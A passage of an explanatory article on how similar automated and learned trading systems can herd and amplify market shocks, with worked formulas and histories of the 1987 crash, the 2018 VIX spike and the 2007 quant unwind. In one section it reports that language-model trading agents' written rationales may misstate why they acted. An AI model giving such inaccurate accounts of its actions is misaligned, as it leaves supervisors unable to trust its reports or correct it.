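# Herding and correlated shocks among automated and learned trading systems

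## How similar trading systems can move a market together

Computer programs take part in most professional share trading, and some now learn their behavior from data instead of following rules written in full by a person. Economists say that traders herd when they buy together or sell together. Strictly, herding means that traders copy one another, but used more loosely, the term also covers traders who act alike because they received the same news or follow the same rule. A correlated shock is an event that pushes the orders of many traders in the same direction at once.

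Hundreds of trading programs that learned from the same price history, run on the same few models or follow the same loss limits may all start selling within the same second after one bad headline. Regulators and economists have debated versions of this worry since the stock market crash of October 1987, which involved programs that could not learn. The debate often treats three claims as one: that traders act alike, that this makes prices less accurate, and that it endangers the financial system. Each claim needs separate evidence, because traders can act alike every day without pushing a price away from what the asset is worth, and even a price that is badly wrong for ten minutes may not cause any bank or fund to fail.

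### Order books, liquidity and leverage

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, an electronic list of the prices at which people have offered to buy or sell and the number of shares at each price. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. Suppose buyers are bidding for 500 shares of some company at $99.99, for 800 at $99.98 and for 1,000 at $99.90. If a fund sells 2,000 shares immediately, it uses up the bids at $99.99 and $99.98 and fills 700 shares of the bid at $99.90, so the best bid drops by nine cents. That drop is the order's market impact. A market has good liquidity when people can trade a lot without moving the price much.

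Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, firms that post bids and asks all day and earn the small gap between them. A market maker tries not to hold a stock for long, and it loses money whenever it buys from someone who knows the price is about to fall. When prices move fast, market makers therefore bid lower, bid for fewer shares or stop bidding, so liquidity tends to be thinnest when many sellers need it. If the bids at $99.98 and $99.90 disappear and the next buyer is waiting at $99.50, the same sale of 2,000 shares lowers the price by 49 cents.

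Leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, can force funds to sell after prices fall. A fund that invests $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans has holdings worth five times its own money. A 4% fall in prices costs the fund $2 million, which leaves it with $48 million of assets and $8 million of its own money, a ratio of six. If its lenders allow no more than five, it has to sell $8 million of assets, a sixth of its holdings. Traders call this deleveraging. The sale also lowers the price of those assets, which can force other leveraged funds that hold them to sell too.

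### Four kinds of automated trader

The oldest kind of automated trading system follows fixed rules. A programmer may instruct it to sell when a price falls below its average for the past 50 days, or to split a pension fund's large order into 400 pieces and send one every minute. Anyone who has the code can work out what the system will do in a given situation.

In supervised prediction, the programmer instead gives the software many past situations, each paired with what the price did next, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the record. A further step turns each prediction into an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes such models as black boxes that typically produce a price or return forecast without an explicit chain of reasoning.

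In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trying out actions, usually in a simulated market, rather than from a list of right answers. It receives a reward, such as profit, and shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. Q-learning, a simple version common in experiments, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The program's final behavior depends partly on which actions it happened to try early on and how those attempts turned out.

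Language-model agents are the newest kind of trading system. A large language model is software that has learned to produce text from a large body of existing text, and in a trading agent it reads market information and chooses the orders. Xia and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent takes in information, stores experiences, reasons about a decision, trades and learns from the outcome. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that some of these agents already trade with real money. They point out that supervision of older trading software assumes that someone has written down the logic, that the system's state is just the firm's record of its positions, and that an approved version will respond in the same way to the same inputs. These assumptions don't hold for a language-model agent. Its written rationale may misstate why it acted, it carries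 memories from one session into the next, and it may choose differently when someone runs it twice on identical inputs.

Learned trading systems base their decisions on training on data or on trial and error, not only on hand-written rules. They include supervised predictors, reinforcement-learning programs and language-model agents. Systems in use often combine learned and hand-written parts. For example, a system may trade on a learned forecast but also follow a hand-written limit on losses. Two such systems with very different forecasts can still behave identically on a day when both reach their loss limits.

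### Where similarity comes from

One source of similarity is copying, which is what "herding" usually suggests, and it can be reasonable. Suppose ten traders decide one after another whether to buy a stock, and each has a private hint that is right somewhat more often than wrong. If the first two buy, the third has reason to buy even when her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. The same reasoning applies to everyone after her, so the last eight purchases reveal nothing about those traders' own hints. If the first two traders' hints were wrong, all ten traders make the same mistake.

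Traders can also act alike because many of them respond to a common signal, such as a headline, a price move or an estimate of volatility (how much a price has been swinging). Commercial data services spread such signals widely. When the American online broker Robinhood (2026) announced software agents that trade for its customers, it listed 11 companies whose data the agents could use for a monthly fee. One of the products costs $8 a month and looks for stocks that are going viral on social media, and every agent whose owner subscribes can work from the same feed.

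Trading programs that share a model or training data may interpret a new situation in the same way even if they receive different news about it. Economists use the term monoculture when many traders rely on the same model, data or provider. European financial firms already rely heavily on outside suppliers for generative AI, which produces text and other content. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, reports that 81% of generative-AI uses rely on commercial models. Almost half of the uses add a step that retrieves relevant documents for the model, and 15% involve some further training, so firms adapt part of what they buy. Most of these uses don't involve placing orders. Robinhood's agents are a clearer example of shared models in trading. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes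 a demonstration in which a customer chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Robinhood is offering the cheapest of the three free until the end of 2026.

Vendors also update the models they host, as Ren and colleagues note, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. One update could change the behavior of thousands of agents on the same day. However, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes copies of the same model less likely to act alike. How closely different models agree on trades has to be measured.

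The last source is a shared risk rule. Many funds size their holdings by volatility, so they halve them when volatility doubles. Two such funds may disagree about every stock they own and still sell on the same afternoon, because the rule doesn't depend on their opinions of the stocks.

Herding in the strict sense requires one trader's action to influence another's, so only copying qualifies. Traders who share a signal, a model or a risk rule could sell together without communicating. Roberts raises the possibility that trading agents might begin to confer with one another and move together into or out of an asset, but a ban on communication between agents would leave shared signals, models and risk rules in place. Copying and these shared causes are hard to tell apart in trading records, partly because a program that sells in response to a price fall is both reacting to a public signal and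 following the traders whose sales moved the price.

### How correlation adds up

A short calculation shows why modest similarity matters so much in a large group. Let N traders each send an order in a given minute, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. Each order varies around zero with variance s², the average squared size of the swings. Let r be the decision correlation between any two of the traders, which measures how closely their orders move together across situations, from −1 to 1. Any pair then has covariance r·s². The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

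Var(average) = [N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²] / N² = (1−r)·s²/N + r·s²

The term (1−r)·s²/N comes from behavior specific to each trader. It shrinks toward zero as the number of traders grows, because their idiosyncratic purchases and sales offset each other. Adding traders does not reduce the term r·s², which comes from what they have in common.

Independent traders would have an average with variance s²/N. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of traders:

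N_eff = N / [1 + (N−1)·r]

The effective number of traders is the number of independent traders who, dividing the same total money among themselves, would produce equally variable total orders. If 100 traders' orders each have variance s² and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average order is 0.007s² + 0.3s² = 0.307s², compared with 0.01s² if they were independent. The 100 traders are therefore equivalent to about 3.3 independent traders.

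| Decision correlation r | Variance of the average order, N = 100 | Effective number of traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 s² | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 s² | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 s² | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 s² | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.000 s² | 1 |

If each trader's order typically swings by $1 million, the combined orders of 100 independent traders typically swing by $10 million. At a correlation of 0.3, they swing by about $55 million. Adding 900 more traders of the same kind raises the effective number of independent traders only from 3.26 to 3.33, because that number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Among 100 traders, even a correlation of 0.01, which an observer might easily miss in any one pair, roughly halves the effective number.

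The formula assumes that all traders are the same size and that every pair has the same correlation at all times. In practice, a few large funds may dominate the total, which lowers the effective number further, and a correlation measured in calm months may be much too low for a bad day, when many risk rules take effect at once. The formula also covers only the group's own orders. The effect on the price depends on how much the rest of the market, including market makers, is willing to buy when the group sells.

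### When acting alike does harm

Highly correlated trading can be good for a market because it can make prices accurate sooner. Suppose a company announces that it has lost its largest customer, and the news lowers the true value of a share from $100 to $95. If traders read the announcement slowly and interpret it differently, the price may drift down over an afternoon, and anyone who buys at $98 on the way down overpays. If a hundred programs interpret it correctly and sell at once, the price reaches $95 within a second.

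Correlated trading can dampen a price move as well as amplify it. When many programs buy because an asset's price has dropped below their estimate of its value, their trades are highly correlated, and their buying limits the fall.

Trading in the same direction does harm only when something else is also present, and one possibility is that the shared view is wrong. If the announcement is a hoax, the same programs push the price to $95 for no reason. Like the orders in the previous section, errors largely cancel across a hundred independent readers but not across a hundred copies of one reader. Forced selling is another possibility, because a fund that must reduce its borrowing sells whether or not it thinks the price is fair. Thin liquidity can do damage even when the shared view is right. If the programs together want to sell far more than the order book can absorb, the price may fall through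 $95 to $88 before buyers arrive. The $7 overshoot is amplification, the part of a price move that traders' own reactions add to the first shock.

Researchers usually test for amplification by checking whether the price recovers after a fall, which would suggest that selling had pushed it too low. A lasting fall suggests that traders were passing on real information. The test is imperfect because fresh news can arrive before the rebound, and some wrong prices take months to correct. An amplified fall endangers the financial system when the losses land on institutions that have borrowed heavily, so that their lenders suffer too, or when those institutions' forced sales lower the prices of assets unrelated to the original news.

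### How much trading is automated, and how much is learned

Algorithmic trading covers far more than trading by learned systems. Under European law, it means trading in which a computer algorithm sets parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* that the definition can apply even where a person controls the trading process, and that machine-learning strategies are one of several examples. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

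Published figures often don't separate learned trading systems from other automated ones. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article for the European Central Bank, attributes 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets to algorithmic trading "based on machine learning", citing a 2025 report on AI in finance. That figure probably covers all algorithmic trading, because estimates of about the same size for all algorithmic trading in American shares date from around 2010, before modern machine learning had spread through finance. It is safer to conclude that algorithms of all kinds handle roughly two thirds of the volume and that the proportion handled by learned systems is unknown.

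Even high-frequency trading, a narrower category of algorithmic trading with very high speed and turnover, is hard to measure. ESMA measured it in 100 European stocks in May 2013 and found that it made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method (CMS, *ESMA*, 2014).

Surveys of use are the best available evidence on learned systems inside financial firms, and they suggest caution. ESMA found that some European firms use AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but that uptake is uneven. The trade publication Finance Magnates reports in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* that 728 firms in 19 countries responded to ESMA's survey, and 395 of them reported 847 uses of AI. Internal work made up 87% of the uses, tools for dealing with customers 10%, and systems that provide investment services 3%, or about 25 cases. These percentages are shares of reported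 uses, not of trading. A firm's own trading algorithm might well count as internal work, and ESMA asked each firm for no more than three main uses. CMS's *ESMA* (2026) notes that the answers date from the summer of 2025, which was before brokers began offering agents to the public on a large scale.

Firms appear reluctant to let language-model agents trade unsupervised. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026) that such agents were "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Research is well ahead of practice. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that tested complete trading agents, most of them published since 2022. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs, and without those costs it is hard to judge whether a firm could run the system profitably. The rules are also unsettled. American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April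 2026, and Ren and colleagues report that the new text excludes generative and agentic AI.

Members of the public have adopted AI agents faster than the firms have. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its trading platform, and in September it announced agents inside its app, which Roberts describes as open to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents. By late September more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in. Robinhood counted nearly 30 million uses of its tools a day, including requests for market data. Roberts describes these uses as agents "transacting", but they come to about 200 a day for each account, far too many for most of them to be trades.

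The money involved is still small. Robinhood's chief executive told investors in October that customers held over $250 million in agent accounts, according to a Chinese transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The whole platform held nearly $400 billion, so agents controlled about 0.06% of it, or roughly $1,700 per agent account. Sums of that size cannot move a large company's share price, though they might move a very small company's if many agents chose its stock in the same minute. For now, Robinhood also requires customers to approve each agent trade unless they switch that setting off. The company has announced a feature, Loops, that will let an agent run a standing strategy overnight.

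## October 1987: one selling rule used by many funds

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, by far the largest one-day drop in the American stock market up to then. Some of the heaviest sellers were pension funds and other institutions using portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall to keep a portfolio above a minimum value. These institutions sold at the same time because they followed similar rules.

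### How portfolio insurance works

A simple version of the rule uses two numbers, a floor and a multiplier. The floor is the lowest value the fund's owner will accept, and the multiplier is how many dollars the fund holds in shares for each dollar it has above the floor. Suppose a fund is worth 100, its floor is 80 and its multiplier is 4. Its cushion, the amount above the floor, is 20, so it holds 4 × 20 = 80 in shares and the other 20 in cash. If the market falls 10%, the shares are worth 72 and the whole fund 92. The cushion is now 12 and the target for shares is 4 × 12 = 48, so the fund sells 24, a third of its shares.

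A price fall reduces the value of the shares, but it reduces the target by the multiplier times as much. The fund sells the difference:

Sale = (multiplier − 1) × shares held × price fall

In the example this is 3 × 80 × 10% = 24. With a multiplier of 1 the fund never trades, and with a higher one it sells more after every fall and buys more after every rise. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same expression for automated risk rules in client portfolios today.

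Most vendors in 1987 calculated the target from option-pricing models, but the trades followed a similar pattern. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reported that a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall.

The rule protects the floor only if the fund can sell on the way down. With a multiplier of 4, a 25% fall before the first sale would use up the whole cushion, because 25% of 80 is 20. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, pointed out that the programs depended on low trading costs and prices that move without jumps, and that the crash undermined both. Most programs still stayed above their floor, though many did worse than expected.

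### The feedback multiplier

One fund's sale barely affects the market. If many funds follow the rule, however, their sales lower prices enough to trigger more sales. Suppose bad news causes a first fall of size d, and each fall leads to selling that produces a further fall k times as large. The second fall is k·d, the third is k²·d, and so on. For k below 1, the total is:

d + k·d + k²·d + … = d / (1 − k)

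If the news lowers prices by 4% and k is 0.5, the market falls 8%, and half of that is amplification. The same news causes a 20% fall when k is 0.8 and a 40% fall when k is 0.9, so when k is near 1, a small increase in it can make the fall much larger. If k is 1 or more, each round of selling causes a fall at least as large as the one before. Prices then keep dropping until the funds run out of shares or abandon the rule, trading stops, or enough other investors decide that shares are cheap.

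The value of k depends on how many dollars of shares the rule sells for each 1% fall and on how far each dollar of sales moves the price. A fund manager who adopts the rule can't see either number for the whole market. Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, and if liquidity had stayed the same, k would have more than quadrupled too.

### What the Brady Commission found

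The decline began on Wednesday, October 14, after news that the American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, which pushed up interest rates, and that members of Congress had proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. According to the Brady Commission, portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and their models had by then required at least $12 billion of sales. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

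Other traders could work out that the insurers were behind on their selling. Hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension funds sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to sell because their customers were withdrawing money.

Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, because this was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of shares. The futures traded in Chicago, and the selling there spread to the New York Stock Exchange through index arbitrage, in which traders buy either the futures or the shares, whichever is cheaper, and sell the other. When futures fell below the value of the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares.

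On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares in New York, where total sales were just under $21 billion. In the futures market, insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion, more than 40% of the volume excluding market makers' own trades, and three firms sold $2.8 billion of that. Across both markets, the insurers' sales were about a seventh of the $41 billion traded. Financial History (2018) identifies one of the insurers as Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, which sold almost $1.1 billion of shares for General Motors' pension fund in 13 batches. When it stopped at about 2 p.m., the Dow recovered briefly, then lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter as other insurers kept selling futures.

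Tuesday's trading gives more direct evidence that the insurers were pushing prices down. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which shut most of them out of the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The insurers' absence may explain only part of the rebound, because during the suspension investors also stopped seeing a frighteningly low futures price on their screens.

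The commission judged that the financial system nearly broke down at midday that day. The futures exchange's clearinghouse, which collects from the losing side of each trade and pays the winning side, owed two New York investment banks about $1.5 billion and did not pay them until late afternoon. Rumors spread that clearinghouses and large firms were failing, and some market makers cut back their trading. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve had promised to supply whatever cash the system needed, and no clearinghouse or major firm defaulted. The commission recommended coordinated trading halts, which exchanges later adopted.

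### Could so little selling cause so large a fall?

Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, argued in 1988 that insurers' sales seemed too small to have lowered prices by 20%. The sales on October 19 came to only 0.2% of the value of all American shares. The economists Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz estimated that the sales should have had about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the crash.

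Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, offered a possible explanation. In their model, buyers use the price as a clue to what other traders know. Suppose a share drops 5% because a pension fund's rule required a sale. Buyers who know this see a bargain, but those who can't tell who is selling have to allow for the chance that someone has learned bad news, so they lower their own estimate of the share's value and hold back. The price then has to fall further to attract them, which triggers more sales under the rule and looks like even worse news. Eventually a slightly larger sale leaves no nearby price at which buyers will take all the shares on offer, and the price drops suddenly to a much lower level. In the model, such crashes can happen with relatively little hedging.

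Insurers might therefore have softened the crash by announcing their sales in advance, since buyers would have known that no bad news lay behind the sales. But the traders who understood the insurers' rules used that knowledge to sell first. The model also shows only that confusion can cause a crash, not how many buyers in October 1987 actually mistook the insurers for informed sellers.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue instead that economists had badly underestimated market impact. (Kyle had worked on the Brady Commission's staff.) New decisions to buy or sell a significant amount come every few minutes in a moderately active share, and about every second in the market as a whole. From this, Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that selling 5% of one day's volume in the whole market is comparable to selling 5% of a single share's daily volume on each of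 225 days in a row. They estimated the size of market impact from more than 400,000 orders that American institutions placed between 2001 and 2005 when changing fund managers. For the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales over four days in 1987, their formula predicts a fall of 16.8%. The Dow actually fell 32%.

The estimate is rough. It drops to about 12% when calculated from the market's volume and volatility over a longer period before the crash, and the same method predicts a 46% fall for the crash of 1929, when prices actually fell 25%. Even the 12% figure is far above the 0.63% implied by the conventional assumption that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 1%.

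Most of the dispute is about the value of k. The commission's lower figure implies that insurers had to sell about $1.2 billion of shares for each 1% fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated that each $1 billion of sales lowered prices by about 1.2%, so k would have been roughly 1.5 if the insurers had followed their models fully. Under the conventional assumption, k was about 0.05, and portfolio insurance would have turned a 10% fall into one of 10.5%. The insurers sold far less than their models required, which may be one reason the fall stopped where it did.

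### The falls in other countries

Portfolio insurance was largely an American practice, but the crash was worldwide. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month and that the American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Asian markets other than Japan's began their steep falls on October 19 before New York opened. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had responded to world share prices before the crash.

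These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that portfolio insurance was the main cause of the worldwide decline. They are less informative about why prices fell so fast in New York on October 19 and 20, because Roll compared falls over the whole month. Computer-directed trading is also a broader category than portfolio insurance, and with only 23 countries it is hard to separate its effect from those of other differences among them. Selling in New York in the week before October 19 may have helped frighten investors abroad. The Brady Commission thought the American market's size made it predictable that other markets would fall with it, but that does not easily explain why most of them fell further.

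Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, doubted that the insurance formula had changed investors' behavior much. People had long sold to limit their losses, and many of the funds that bought portfolio insurance might have sold without it. Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash and found that 5.5% of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop losses. About half of the institutions had been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days before, and Shiller suspected that this led many of them to treat the first price falls as the start of another crash. However, the survey counted institutions rather than dollars, and a few very large users can sell more than many small ones.

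The Dow closed at 1,738 on October 19, about 770 points below its level four trading days earlier. Over the following days it settled between 1,900 and 2,000, regaining between a fifth and a third of the loss. This partial recovery suggests that investors had come to value shares less and that forced selling temporarily drove prices below even that lower value. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, similarly concluded in its own 1988 study that trading strategies based on futures had made the decline faster and deeper but had not been its only cause.

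### February 2018: opposite bets, the same order

The same kind of feedback appeared on February 5, 2018, in products that let investors bet on volatility. Their prices followed futures on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American shares to swing over the next month. Some were designed to deliver twice the daily return on these futures, and others to deliver the exact opposite of the return, so their owners gained when volatility fell.

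Suppose a doubling product and an inverse product each have $100 million of assets. The doubling product holds $200 million of VIX futures, and the inverse product has a short position of $100 million, which loses money when futures rise. If futures rise 10%, the doubling product's assets grow to $120 million and its holding to $220 million. It now needs $240 million of futures, so it buys $20 million. The inverse product's assets shrink to $90 million while its short position grows to $110 million, so it also has to buy $20 million, even though its customers made the opposite bet.

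Both types of product traded just before 4:15 p.m., when they published their values for the day. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), other traders knew this and appear to have begun bidding up VIX futures at about 3:30 p.m. The higher price forced the products to buy more. At 4:08 p.m., traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the market, within one minute. The VIX rose 20 points that day, its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash, and one inverse product lost 84% of its value and soon closed. Gennotte and Leland's explanation fits this case poorly, because traders expected the forced buying and knew the reason for it.

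These products had only about $4 billion of assets at the end of 2017. Dealers who sold them VIX futures protected themselves by selling share-index futures, which added to that day's 4% fall in American shares. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, notes that measures of volatility in currencies and interest rates moved much less, as one would expect if forced trading in one small market had caused part of the spike. Claudio Borio, then head of the BIS's monetary and economic department, compared the episode with portfolio insurance in 1987 (Central Bank News, 2018), but the damage spread much less far. Borio said the turbulence had only small effects on government bonds and exchange rates (Borio and Shin, 2018, *BIS Quarterly Review, March 2018*).

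## August 2007: shared holdings, leverage and fire-sale networks

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds lost record amounts on American shares. Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and many trade with borrowed money. Most of the losing funds were quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose their trades. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites newspaper reports of losses of 5% to 30% for the month at funds with some of the steadiest records in the industry. The losses began on Tuesday, August 7, and continued through Thursday. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday and fell 2.95% on Thursday. The funds' positions recovered much of their losses on Friday.

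### How the funds could lose in a calm market

Most of the affected funds were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares its model rates highly and sells short an equal value of shares the model rates poorly. To sell short, the fund borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, so it gains if their price falls. If the whole market drops 5%, the fund loses about 5% on the shares it owns and gains about 5% on the shares it sold short.

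This design protects a fund from moves in the overall market but not from trades by other funds with the same positions. Suppose several funds own share A and have sold share B short, and one of them has to close both positions quickly. It sells A, which lowers the price of A, and buys back B, which raises the price of B. The other funds then lose on both positions. An index that includes A and B hardly changes, because the purchases offset the sales.

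### Reconstructing the losses from share prices

Hedge funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy and calculated what it would have earned each day. The strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better:

w = −(R − R_avg) / N

Here N is the number of shares in the market, R is one share's return on the previous day, R_avg is the average return across all N, and w is the size of the position in that share, which is negative for a short sale. If the average share was unchanged yesterday, the strategy buys a share that fell 3% and sells short an equal amount of one that rose 3%. It makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse, which they often do because a burst of selling can push a price too low for a day or so.

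The strategy loses money when yesterday's price moves continue, so it is useful for detecting a large fund closing its positions. The shares the fund owns fall day after day as it sells them, and the shares it sold short rise as it buys them back. A simulated trader who bets that these moves will reverse therefore loses money on both.

Khandani and Lo ran the simulation on several thousand American shares from January 1995 to August 2007, ignoring trading costs. They first assumed a fund with $100 million of its own money, $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short. They then assumed the same positions with only $25 million of the fund's own money, which made each gain or loss four times as large relative to that money. They call this leverage of 8 to 1 because they count both the shares bought and the shares sold short.

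| Day in August 2007 | Simulated return, 2-to-1 leverage | Simulated return, 8-to-1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Even at the lower leverage, the three-day loss was 7.6 times a typical three-day swing in 2006. At 8 to 1, the fund would have lost a quarter of its money by Thursday night. Friday's gain would have brought it back to about 7% below where it started on Tuesday, but only if it still held its full positions. Khandani and Lo believe that many managers had cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday, either by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Those managers took the losses and missed part of the recovery.

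The leverage ratio of 8 to 1 is also an inference. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but 0.15% in 2006, as more money competed for the same small profits. Khandani and Lo calculated that a manager in 2006 would have needed leverage of just under 8 to 1 to match the 1998 returns. Actual funds may have borrowed more or less.

### The unwind hypothesis

From these results Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large market-neutral portfolio was sold quickly on August 7 and 8. They suggested that the seller was a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that had lost money on American mortgage debt. Such a firm may find it hard to sell mortgage bonds in a crisis, so it sells shares to raise cash. The date fits this account, because firms usually take several business days to value their holdings after the end of a month, and July had been a very bad month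 for credit. The first seller's trades then moved prices and caused losses at similar funds, which reduced their own positions and caused further losses on August 9.

Friday's quick reversal is good evidence that the selling had pushed prices away from fair value. The pattern of losses by company size points more specifically to quantitative funds. Khandani and Lo sorted shares into ten groups by company size, and the largest three-day losses, of 8% to 9%, came in four of the middle groups. Quantitative funds would likely prefer these shares, because the largest companies offer the strategy little profit and the smallest are hard to trade in bulk.

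Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy through August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered enormous losses on bonds. The simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. To explain the difference from 2007, they proposed that more firms had come to hold both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, that these portfolios had grown much larger, and that the funds were borrowing more. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations or identify the first seller, and they asked readers to treat their account with skepticism.

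Khandani and Lo's second study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 American companies between July and September 2007. It found signs of a brief round of selling on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday, August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. The daily simulation first showed a large loss on Tuesday because its strategy loses only when a move lasts into a second day. Portfolios built on standard measures of cheapness had been losing value throughout July, so the first sellers may have started slowly and then sped up.

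In a simulation based on the trading records, a market maker who bought shares that had just fallen and sold those that had just risen made money before and after that week but lost money during it. The loss was smaller for traders who could hold their positions longer. Khandani and Lo concluded that some market makers, possibly including high-frequency hedge funds, cut back from August 8. The later losses therefore reflect fewer buyers as well as more selling, and nobody has separated the two effects precisely.

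### Why the portfolios were alike

The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another. Khandani and Lo point out that the funds' models were based on the same historical data and so tended to find the same patterns, for example that shares which look cheap relative to profits tend to do well later. Many managers also used the same commercial software, from suppliers such as MSCI Barra and Northfield, to measure risk and build portfolios. Learned trading systems trained on the same price history could converge in the same way.

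The funds' success made their overlapping holdings more dangerous. At the start of 2007, hedge funds that bought and shorted shares managed more than $160 billion in one industry database. As money flowed in, the profit on each trade shrank, and managers borrowed more to keep their returns up. This put more leveraged money in the same positions, and a smaller loss was enough to make each fund sell.

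Funds that hold the same positions can lose money together even if those positions have no economic rationale. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. If one large fund abandons the strategy quickly, all the others lose money. The losses of August 2007 are therefore weak evidence that the funds' models had stopped predicting returns. The failure of their risk models is clearer. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row, which should essentially never happen. The risk models had estimated the danger from past price swings, which did not reflect what would happen if the funds all sold at once.

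Several quantitative managers collapsed, according to the second Khandani and Lo study. The wider financial crisis that began that summer came from mortgage lending. Because firms held many of the same shares, some of the losses spread to firms that owned no mortgages, but there is little sign that the quantitative funds' troubles made the banking crisis much worse.

### How one fund's loss reaches another

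Economists study this kind of spread with network models that link each fund to every asset it owns. Two funds that own the same asset have overlapping portfolios, which connects them even if they have never dealt with each other. If funds 1 and 2 both own a certain share, and funds 2 and 3 both own a certain bond, sales by fund 1 can lead to losses at fund 3, even if funds 1 and 3 have no holdings in common. Limiting how much firms may lend to one another doesn't prevent these losses from spreading, because they spread through prices.

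Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014), in *Vulnerable Banks*, break the process into four steps: a loss, the sales needed to restore leverage, the market impact of those sales, and a second round of losses at everyone who holds the same assets. Suppose fund A has assets of $100 million, of which $10 million is its own money (its equity) and $90 million is borrowed. A 2% fall leaves it with assets of $98 million and equity of $8 million, so it must sell $18 million to get back to assets of ten times equity. A general formula gives the same answer:

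Sales = assets × (debt / equity) × price fall = 100 × 9 × 2% = 18

The portfolio insurers of 1987 followed the same formula, with a multiplier where fund A has its leverage.

Now suppose that fund A lost the money on mortgage bonds and raises the $18 million by selling shares. If each $10 million of sales lowers the price of those shares by 0.5%, fund A's sales lower it by 0.9%. Fund B started with $10 million of equity and owns $100 million of the same shares, but no mortgage bonds. It loses $0.9 million, leaving assets of $99.1 million and equity of $9.1 million. Fund A's bond loss therefore leads fund B to sell $8.1 million of shares, about 8% of its holdings, to restore its leverage.

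Fund B's sales lower the price by another 0.4%. If B is the only other leveraged owner, each new round of sales is less than half the size of the last, and the selling soon stops. But if ten funds like B own the shares, they respond to the first 0.9% fall by selling $81 million, which lowers the price by about 4% and forces an even larger round of sales. None of the ten funds has to be reckless for this to happen, since each has the same leverage as B had when it was alone.

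### The matrix form, and what it measures

With many banks and many assets, Greenwood and colleagues write the whole chain as one product:

R₂ = M L M′ A B M F₁

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- F₁ is the list of initial price changes, one for each asset.
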